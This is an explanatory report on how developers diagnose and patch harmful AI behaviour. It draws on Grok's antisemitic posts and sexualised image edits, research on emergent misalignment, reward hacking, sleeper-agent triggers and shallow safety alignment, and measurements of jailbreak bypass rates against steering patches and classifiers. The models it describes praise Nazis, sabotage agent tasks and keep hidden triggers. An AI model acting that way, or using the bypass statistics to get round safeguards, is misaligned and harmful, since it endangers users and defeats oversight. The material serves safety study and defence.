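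Some of the posts also don't fit xAI's explanation. If the instructions caused the posts by making Grok echo hostile threads, it should have behaved normally in threads that weren't hostile. But Engadget's report on the apology says some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The historian Angus Johnston disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, and KnowTechie reports that he cited cases in which Grok started the hateful content itself.

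The fix doesn't settle the matter, because xAI changed more than one thing. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X and mentioned updating the model. If a new filter was blocking hateful posts, their disappearance would not show that the deleted lines had caused them. Observers also noticed that xAI had deleted a different line, which instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Messing, an expert cited in Engadget's earlier article, doubted that this line was the main cause.

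Dubiński and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They put almost exact copies of two of the three lines that xAI blamed into GPT-4.1's system prompt, and the unmodified model gave no misaligned answers. But with the same prompt, versions of GPT-4.1 that they had trained to write insecure code showed especially high misalignment. GPT-4.1 is not Grok, and the researchers asked general questions rather than showing the model extremist threads. Still, the experiment shows that such lines can trigger misalignment in one checkpoint but not in another.

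The prompt and the weights probably both contributed, as in the second invented example. PolitiFact's experts also thought that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it drew on had probably all played a part. xAI could test this by publishing failure rates for the same threads with and without the blamed prompt lines, on the July checkpoint and an earlier one. Deleting the lines was still the right first step, because it was quick and the harm was spreading in public.

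Within days, xAI described another fault, in its newly released Grok 4. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company said that Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for one, the model searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts again. Web search supplied the bad content, and turning it off would have been a simple way to confirm this.

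### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Even a tendency in the weights can be easy to reverse. The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and it began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

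In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI caused emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers also caused emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers.

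They compared the model's internal signals before and after training to see what the training had changed. This is a more detailed version of the third test, and it has four steps.

1. Run both versions on the same prompts. Use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals down into many separate features, to measure how active each feature is.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose after the training.
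3. Apply activation steering to each of the top features, replacing the internal signal h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and the number α sets the strength. A feature matters if a positive α makes the original model misbehave and a negative α makes the faulty one behave.
4. Read the texts that activate the feature most, to see what it represents.

Ten of the 2.1 million features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad advice more likely. This would also strengthen those characters' other habits.

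The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A developer that monitors such features might catch a fault that ordinary testing misses.

Reversing the misalignment took very little training. Fine-tuning the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

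The repair was less complete on other measures. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples from the same field undo the original training better, while examples from another field mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading. A developer should therefore include examples of the original fault in its corrective training, even if users complain only about the side effects.

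The researchers also caution that their results don't show light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behaviour. They already knew what the fault was, a grader could detect it easily, and it came from one short round of training. A commercial model goes through much longer and more varied post-training, and its developer may not know which part caused a fault.

Later studies support the idea that emergent misalignment builds on features learned in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment to up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones nearly to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment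 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of a model's internal signals before any bad training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in models that also process images, and traces it to a very small number of internal directions.

If these studies are right, a rollback undoes the training that strengthened the malicious characters but leaves the characters in the base model. Their presence there is a poor reason to retire the base model, because any replacement trained on ordinary web text would probably contain them too.

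### Repairs that work only in some settings

A repaired model can pass the tests that revealed the fault and still fail elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025). Their models learned to reward hack, or cheat to get a high score in training, for example by making a coding test pass without solving the problem. The models also became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks.

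As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent sabotages 10% of its tasks before safety training. It might still sabotage 7% afterwards, even though its chat results look perfect. A developer that sells both a chat application and a coding agent could safely return the model to the chat application but would have to keep it out of the coding agent.

Dubiński and colleagues studied the same problem on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o scored 0% with the same prompt. The remaining failures were concentrated in two of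 the eight questions.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Their finding qualifies the result of Wang and colleagues, who needed only about 120 examples to suppress the misaligned answers in a similar model but did not report asking their general questions in a code-like format. The rate of misaligned answers that remained is small, and for a mild harm it might not matter. But if people used the triggering prompt a million times a day, the model would still give 4,100 misaligned answers a day.

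The gap can be much wider when good and bad examples are mixed in the same training run. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on ordinary recipes and on fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. GPT-4o then behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

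An outside tester would be unlikely to guess that fishing was the trigger. The developer has a better chance because it has the training data. In the fifth test, the developer should write some prompts that imitate the format and subjects of any suspect data, as well as testing new settings in general.

Another reason to test agent tasks separately is that standard benchmarks can fail to identify which model is dangerous as an agent. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared several models fine-tuned on different agent data. All of them got worse by similar amounts on four standard safety benchmarks, and none lost general ability on a widely used knowledge test, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites further evidence that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness behaves differently in agents than in chat.

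There is less evidence about languages. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes earlier research in which harmful training examples in one language compromised a multilingual model's safety. This shows that damage can spread between languages, but repairs may not, so a developer that retrains a model in English should still test it in the other languages its customers use. xAI's account of Grok also gives a reason to replay whole conversations. If the model was reinforcing what users had said earlier, testing it with single messages would have missed the fault.

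Some developers try to prevent the problem during training with inoculation prompting. They add to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general tendency. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

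In smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the inoculating instruction became a trigger for misaligned answers. The effect was weaker when GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. Repeating the instruction after training then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped, as part of a change that cut the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. These differences may help explain why the method worked better at Anthropic, whose models learned from their own answers and reasoned before giving them. A developer that repeats a post-training run could use the method, but should test the resulting model with the inoculating instruction and with similar ones.

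### Behaviour that survives safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in most situations and harmfully when they saw a trigger. The triggered behaviour persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attempts to make it misbehave. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives an example of a trigger, a system prompt that states the current year. A model with this trigger could pass every test before release and turn harmful on a later date.

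The study showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but it did not show how often such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers had put it there. The work on conditional misalignment partly addresses this, since no one designed the triggers those models learned from their training data. Researchers have also looked for ways to find triggers without guessing them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares tools that look for changes in a model's internal signals, an approach related to the one Wang and colleagues used.

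The second study, by Qi and colleagues, helps explain why safety training can be so fragile. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

They measured it by comparing a base model with the version that had received safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. If the safety-trained model gives token w the probability p(w) and the base model gives it q(w), the difference between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

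D = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

D is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. In both Llama and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Safety training had taught the models to open with a refusal but had done little to change how they would continue a harmful answer once it had begun.

Two further results support this. When the researchers made the base version of Llama-2-7B start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training. Conversely, when a harmful answer had already begun, the safety-trained models' rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

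Shallow alignment also helps explain why further training can undo safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were in the first few tokens. Earlier work had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, so the sixth test matters for any model that customers fine-tune. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to users unprompted, and that fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this more common.

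Researchers have since explained the problem further and found partial remedies. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that common training methods barely affect later tokens because the base model already continues a harmful answer consistently once it has begun, which leaves only a weak training signal at those positions. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), models trained in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times more strongly than models trained with the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that even late in an answer, models keep an internal signal of whether it is harmful, which a safeguard could use without retraining the model.

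*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow. It proposes having a model assess the request before answering, and in its tests this spread the effect of safety training over the whole assessment. However, Qi and colleagues tested two small models from several years ago, so their exact figures may not apply to today's leading commercial models.

When alignment is shallow, meaning that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of the model's responses, a sudden loss of refusals doesn't imply that the last update taught the model anything harmful. The update may only have undone that change. Rolling back the update would then restore the refusals, but they would be as easy to remove as before. If the harm is severe enough to require a more robust fix, the developer has to repeat the safety training with a method that also affects later tokens.

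### Knowledge from pretraining

Some harms, such as help with making a pathogen more dangerous, depend on what a model knows. Most of that knowledge comes from pretraining, and safety training may leave it in the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of a model from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on an ordinary collection of documents and others on a version without texts related to dangerous biology. The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more precise filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for further checking. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss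 of unrelated abilities.

Researchers filtered biology texts out of models' pretraining data, then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on similar texts. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The researchers also ran a version of the sixth test, comparing filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful material. After harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not increase. This is good evidence that circuit breaking only hides knowledge that is still in the weights, while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

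The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer, so a model with web search may be able to look up what was filtered out. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, but no defence worked when the researchers combined supplied texts with further training. The models were also small, and the tests used multiple-choice and similar questions about relatively harmless facts, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for a leading model.

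Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works better when a behaviour depends on precise facts. A model can't give accurate laboratory instructions it has never learned, but it needs no special information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the results so far.

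If the fault is dangerous knowledge, every checkpoint built on the same base model probably shares it, so rolling back to an earlier one won't help. The developer can restrict access or put a classifier in front of the model, but removing the knowledge reliably requires a new base model. If the fault is a bad tendency, repeating the post-training makes more sense, because a new base model is expensive and may not fix the problem.

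### From diagnosis to what must go

When the tests leave more than one possible cause, the developer should assume the one that is easiest to fix only if the harm is mild or reversible. If the harm is severe and permanent, it should assume the deepest cause consistent with the results until further tests rule it out. For example, a developer that can't tell whether a prompt or a checkpoint made its model encourage suicide should remove both.

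| What the tests show | Where the tendency lies | What must go | What can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure stops when the developer removes one instruction, tool or memory, and the bare checkpoint also behaves well with similar prompts | On the surface | The prompt or setting | The checkpoint |
| The current checkpoint fails only with certain prompts, and the previous one doesn't fail with them | In the weights, with the prompt as a trigger | The prompt at once, then the checkpoint | The previous checkpoint |
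| The bare current checkpoint fails often and the previous one rarely | In the last update | The current checkpoint | The previous checkpoint |
| Several checkpoints fail, and a small repair works only in chat or wears off after harmless training | In post-training | The post-training run, which the developer repeats with better data or methods | The base model |
| The base model has dangerous knowledge, which returns after repairs | In pretraining | The base model and every checkpoint built on it | The prompts, tools and filters |

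## Testing how easily a patch is bypassed

Once a developer knows which part of the product to change, it can build a patch. The patch will usually stop the exact prompts that exposed the fault, because the developer had them while building it. But some users will word the same harmful request differently, and many more will make harmless requests that resemble it.

A good patch prevents close variants of the failure while still letting the model answer similar harmless requests. A developer has to measure both, because a model that refuses everything prevents every variant, and an unpatched model rarely refuses harmless requests.

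### How PatchBench scores a patch

Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench, a benchmark that scores patches on both measures. It uses failures that particular models actually produced, because a prompt that a model already refuses leaves nothing to fix. The researchers collected these failures in five steps.

1. Gather 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, then discard duplicates, faulty items and prompts with only vaguely harmful intent. This left 15,314.
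2. Put them to eight open-weight models from four companies, which gave 122,512 answers.
3. Use WildGuard, a safety classifier, to find the answers that were harmful and did what the prompt asked. There were 6,380.
4. Have a language model compare each model's harmful answers in pairs and rank them by how harmful they were.
5. Review the top 200 for each model by hand and keep 50.

Of the resulting 400 failures, 38.5% concern weapons, 36.0% cyberattacks, and 25.5% crime, fraud and abuse.

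For each failure, a language model then wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants: paraphrases, translations, and versions with small changes to spelling, capitals or punctuation. The other ten were harmless. Five kept the structure of the original request but asked for something innocent, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. Suppose the failure was a request for help with poisoning a neighbour's dog. One harmless prompt might ask for help with training a neighbour's dog, and another might ask which foods are poisonous to dogs.

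The two scores are simple percentages:

correction score = share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses

preservation score = share of the 10 harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse

The researchers tested four kinds of activation steering, all of which push a model's internal signals towards refusal.

- AST applies the same push to every prompt.
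- CAST applies that push only when the signals resemble those of harmful prompts.
- AdaSteer calculates how hard to push for each prompt, and adds an opposing push to protect harmless ones.
- AlphaSteer learns a push that shrinks to almost nothing on harmless prompts.

The table gives the correction score first and the preservation score second, in percent. Higher is better for both.

| Model | No patch | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
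|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 |

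Every patch made the model refuse more harmful variants, but also more harmless requests. The size of this side effect varied widely. Gemma 4B refused 71.6% of harmless requests similar to the harmful ones with AST, but only 13.3% with AdaSteer, which also stopped slightly more of the harmful prompts.

No method was best on every model. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen 3B but made Llama 8B refuse a quarter of harmless neighbouring requests. AST interfered most with harmless requests on all four small models, but was among the methods that interfered least on the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4-Scout. Developers therefore have to test patches on their own models instead of choosing them from published scores.

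### What a general ability test misses

Developers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check a patch for side effects. Canesse and colleagues found that the test can miss most of the damage. These are the changes on Llama 8B, in percentage points.

| Patch | MMLU | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | −2.5 | −23.3 |
| AdaSteer | −5.8 | −31.8 |
| AST | −6.2 | −49.3 |
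| CAST | −0.1 | −26.3 |

CAST hardly changed the MMLU result, but the model began refusing over a quarter more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. MMLU questions rarely resemble requests for weapons or malware, so a patch can leave those answers intact and still make the model refuse a chemistry teacher's harmless question.

The reverse happened on Mistral 7B, where AdaSteer lowered the preservation score by only 3.2 points but the MMLU score by 11.9 points. A developer needs both tests, because a patch can harm unrelated abilities without causing many refusals.

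The benchmark's scores are fairly reliable for what they measure. WildGuard, which also decided whether each reply was a refusal, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 92.6% of 202 examples. It missed refusals more often than it labelled other replies as refusals, so the true correction scores are probably a little higher and the true preservation scores a little lower. When a different language model wrote the neighbours, the patches' average scores changed by about two points or less, except for CAST's preservation score, which fell by 6.4 points.

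A more important limit is that nobody tried to defeat these patches. The variants are ordinary rewordings, and the researchers had tuned each patch on prompts of the same kinds. Someone who studied a patch for weaknesses could probably bypass it more often than the scores suggest. The study also covered only activation steering, so it doesn't show whether classifiers or corrective fine-tuning have the same side effects.

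### One patch in detail

AdaSteer had the highest correction score on Llama 8B. Subtracting each score from 100 gives its two error rates.

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse | 68.8% | 11.5% |
| Harmless neighbours that the model refuses | 2.9% | 34.7% |

This patch cut the number of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse by 83%, but it also made refusals of similar but harmless prompts twelve times as common.

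Whether that is a good trade depends on who sends such prompts. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day that resemble the failure, and 1% of them are harmful (both figures are invented). The patch then stops 573 harmful requests a day and wrongly refuses about 31,500 extra harmless ones, or 55 for each harmful request stopped. That may be acceptable if the harm is a chemical attack, but for a milder harm, the patch would annoy many people for little benefit.

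### Why a low rate per prompt can mislead

A person who wants a harmful answer can try again after a refusal. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the success rate of a single rewording. For the AdaSteer patch, p is 0.115, so ten tries give

1 − 0.885¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, or about 70%.

The first success now takes about nine tries on average. Before the patch, the request usually worked immediately, and now it takes a few minutes. That delay will deter people who are only curious, but not people who already plan to misuse the model.

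| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a bypass below 5% over 100 tries, a developer would need a success rate below about 0.05% per try, which a small test can't demonstrate. If 1,000 rewordings all fail, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which gives a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

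These calculations assume that one failed try doesn't change the odds of the next. In practice it often does, so the results can be too high or too low.

The assumption overstates the danger when a patch repairs some failures completely and others not at all. Suppose it fixes 44 of 50 failures and leaves six unchanged. The average success rate is 12%, but ten tries at one of these requests also succeed only 12% of the time, because they either all work or all fail. Angell and colleagues' results on repeated queries are consistent with this. If every query had carried the average risk of 1.6% per try, practically all of them would have produced a harmful answer within 10,000 tries, but only 74.0% did.

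The assumption understates the danger when people learn from refusals. An attacker changes whatever seemed to cause the last refusal, rather than rewording the request at random. Attackers can also share what works, so a wording that one person found on the tenth try may be the first one others use.

A developer can check the first problem with data it already has. Besides the average, it should count the failures for which at least one variant got through. If the average is 11.5% and variants got through for only six of 50 failures, those six need more work. If a few variants got through for nearly all 50, the patch is weak everywhere, and the 70% estimate is closer to the truth. To check the second problem, the developer has to pay skilled people to attack the patch.

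### Patching from a few examples

No known safeguard stops every bypass attempt, so some researchers have looked for ways to react faster. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, and proposes blocking a whole class of bypasses after seeing only a few examples of it.

1. Detect a successful bypass in service, if necessary after the user has already received the answer.
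2. Have a language model write about 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Fine-tune the classifier that screens inputs on these imitations and on ordinary harmless prompts.
4. Set the classifier's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless prompts as before.

The researchers tested it on six known kinds of bypass against three models, including GPT-4o. After the classifier was given one example of each kind, bypasses of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions succeeded 93.6% less often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

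The difference between 99.6% and 93.6% is substantial when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts worked before the patch. Afterwards, 0.2% of attempts with the original technique would work, compared with 3.2% of attempts with altered versions. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 2% for the original and 28% for the altered versions. When a developer announces that a patch blocks a reported technique, as Anthropic did with its figure of over 99% for Fable 5, outsiders should ask for the corresponding figure for altered versions.

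The altered versions came from a fixed list and weren't designed with knowledge of the new classifier, so 93.6% is also an optimistic figure against a persistent attacker. The method also works only after an attack has succeeded and the developer has noticed it. A few successes before the patch do little damage if the output is spam or insults, but even one may be too many if it is a pathogen design.

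### How well classifiers resist determined attackers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training them on examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

The original system used one classifier for requests and another for replies. After testers found ways past both, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried a classifier that checks each reply together with its request. They then reduced the computation needed by adding a quick first screen that sends only suspicious conversations to a full classifier. In the final version, this screen is a probe, a very small classifier that takes the protected model's internal signals as input.

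The company paid testers to look for serious bypasses of each version. Testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A bypass counted as serious if it worked on more than five of them and produced answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
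|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Quick screen, then full classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The only serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and no tester found a bypass that worked on all eight questions. The final version needs 3.5% of the computing power the first version used.

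This protection is far stronger than any steering patch in PatchBench offered, though the two studies tested different models and requests. The ranking of the last three systems is much less certain, because it depends on eight bypasses in total. If the final version were as weak as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 bypasses in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding no more than one. If it were as strong as the third system, finding one or none would not have been unusual.

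The test may also understate what the best attackers can do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts outside the paid programme found bypasses of the third system that worked on all its questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relies on a single group of testers can easily overestimate the strength of its patch, because other attackers may find bypasses that the group missed.

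Bypassing a classifier sometimes makes the model's answers worse, which gives some extra protection. Two of the bypasses that worked against the original system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Since the size of the drop varied this much, other bypasses may reduce accuracy even less.

The refusal rate should be read as carefully as an MMLU score. The final version refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. But most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so if the refusals fall mainly on biologists and chemists, those users could face a much higher rate than the average. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the full classifiers did. A developer should therefore report refusals separately for the professions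 that work closest to the forbidden subject.

Combining two safeguards helps most when they fail on different prompts. Suppose each one misses 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if both miss the same attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the errors of the probe and a full classifier were more independent than those of two full classifiers, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. A second classifier trained in the same way on the same examples as the first may add much less protection than a developer expects.

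### How much expert time a bypass takes

Hours of skilled work are a better measure than success per prompt when the attacker can learn. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal bypass, meaning one approach that works across many harmful requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

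In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports from the institute's work that the time needed to bypass some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Experts needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. This suggests that developers have concentrated their safeguards on the most severe harms, so a patch for a moderate harm may get none of that protection.

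The institute eventually bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time needed to do so is increasing only for certain models and categories. Davies found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to bypasses (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and attributes the improvement to developers' effort on safeguards. A newer, more capable replacement is therefore not necessarily harder to misuse.

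Seven hours is the time needed to find a bypass. Whoever finds one can then use it on many requests without repeating that work, and can share it with others, until the developer closes it. Seven hours is also little time for a criminal group or a state. The same patch might therefore be good enough against bored teenagers but useless against people planning an attack, so a developer has to decide in advance which of them it needs to stop.

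These hours can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the institute and the company used different testers, systems and definitions of success. The figures are most useful for comparing one developer's successive patches under the same test.

### When safeguards fail without an attacker

A patch can also fail when nobody is trying to get past it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

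OpenAI published no failure rate by length, so outsiders can't tell how steep the decline was. But even without any decline, a long conversation is riskier because it contains more replies. If each reply had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of at least one. A failure rate that rises with length increases the risk further. People in distress are also among those likely to have long conversations, so a test with single messages would miss the users who most need the patch's protection.

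A classifier added as a patch can still miss harmful content. OpenAI found that some got through because its classifier had rated it as less serious than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds, which would normally also increase false alarms.

Later updates seem to have helped. In October 2025 The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, which could still leave up to one failure in 20. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the company added summaries of safety-relevant context. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, these improved its measure of safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Users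 showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, so the patch apparently did little to worsen ordinary use. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company still describes risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

A developer can measure the decline by putting the same critical message at different points in otherwise similar conversations, for example after 1, 20, 100 and 300 messages. If the failure rate rises as conversations get longer, the developer could cap the length of conversations on sensitive subjects, or restart them in a fresh context with a summary of the earlier messages, while it works on the cause.

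### Grok's image editing in 2026

xAI's attempts to restrict Grok's image editing show what can happen when a company patches a product in service and outsiders do the testing. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures on the platform, even ones that other people had posted. Users quickly began asking Grok to undress people. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who monitored Grok's account on X for 24 hours in early January. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. Some images showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at no fewer than 23,000.

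xAI responded in stages. On 2 January Grok's account admitted lapses in safeguards and said that xAI was urgently fixing them, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). A week later the company restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. But the standalone Grok app still let anyone generate images without a subscription, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported.

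On 14 January X announced a stronger measure. Storey's *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* quotes the company's statement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that the restriction included paying users. The company also promised to block the generation of such images on X in countries where they are illegal.

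The announcement covered Grok on X, but people could also reach Grok through its own website and its image tool, Grok Imagine. The research group AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that both could still produce sexualised images of individuals. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of that content may have been legal adult material showing nobody real, so the share does not measure how often the patch failed.

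In a more direct test for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results.

| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
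|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

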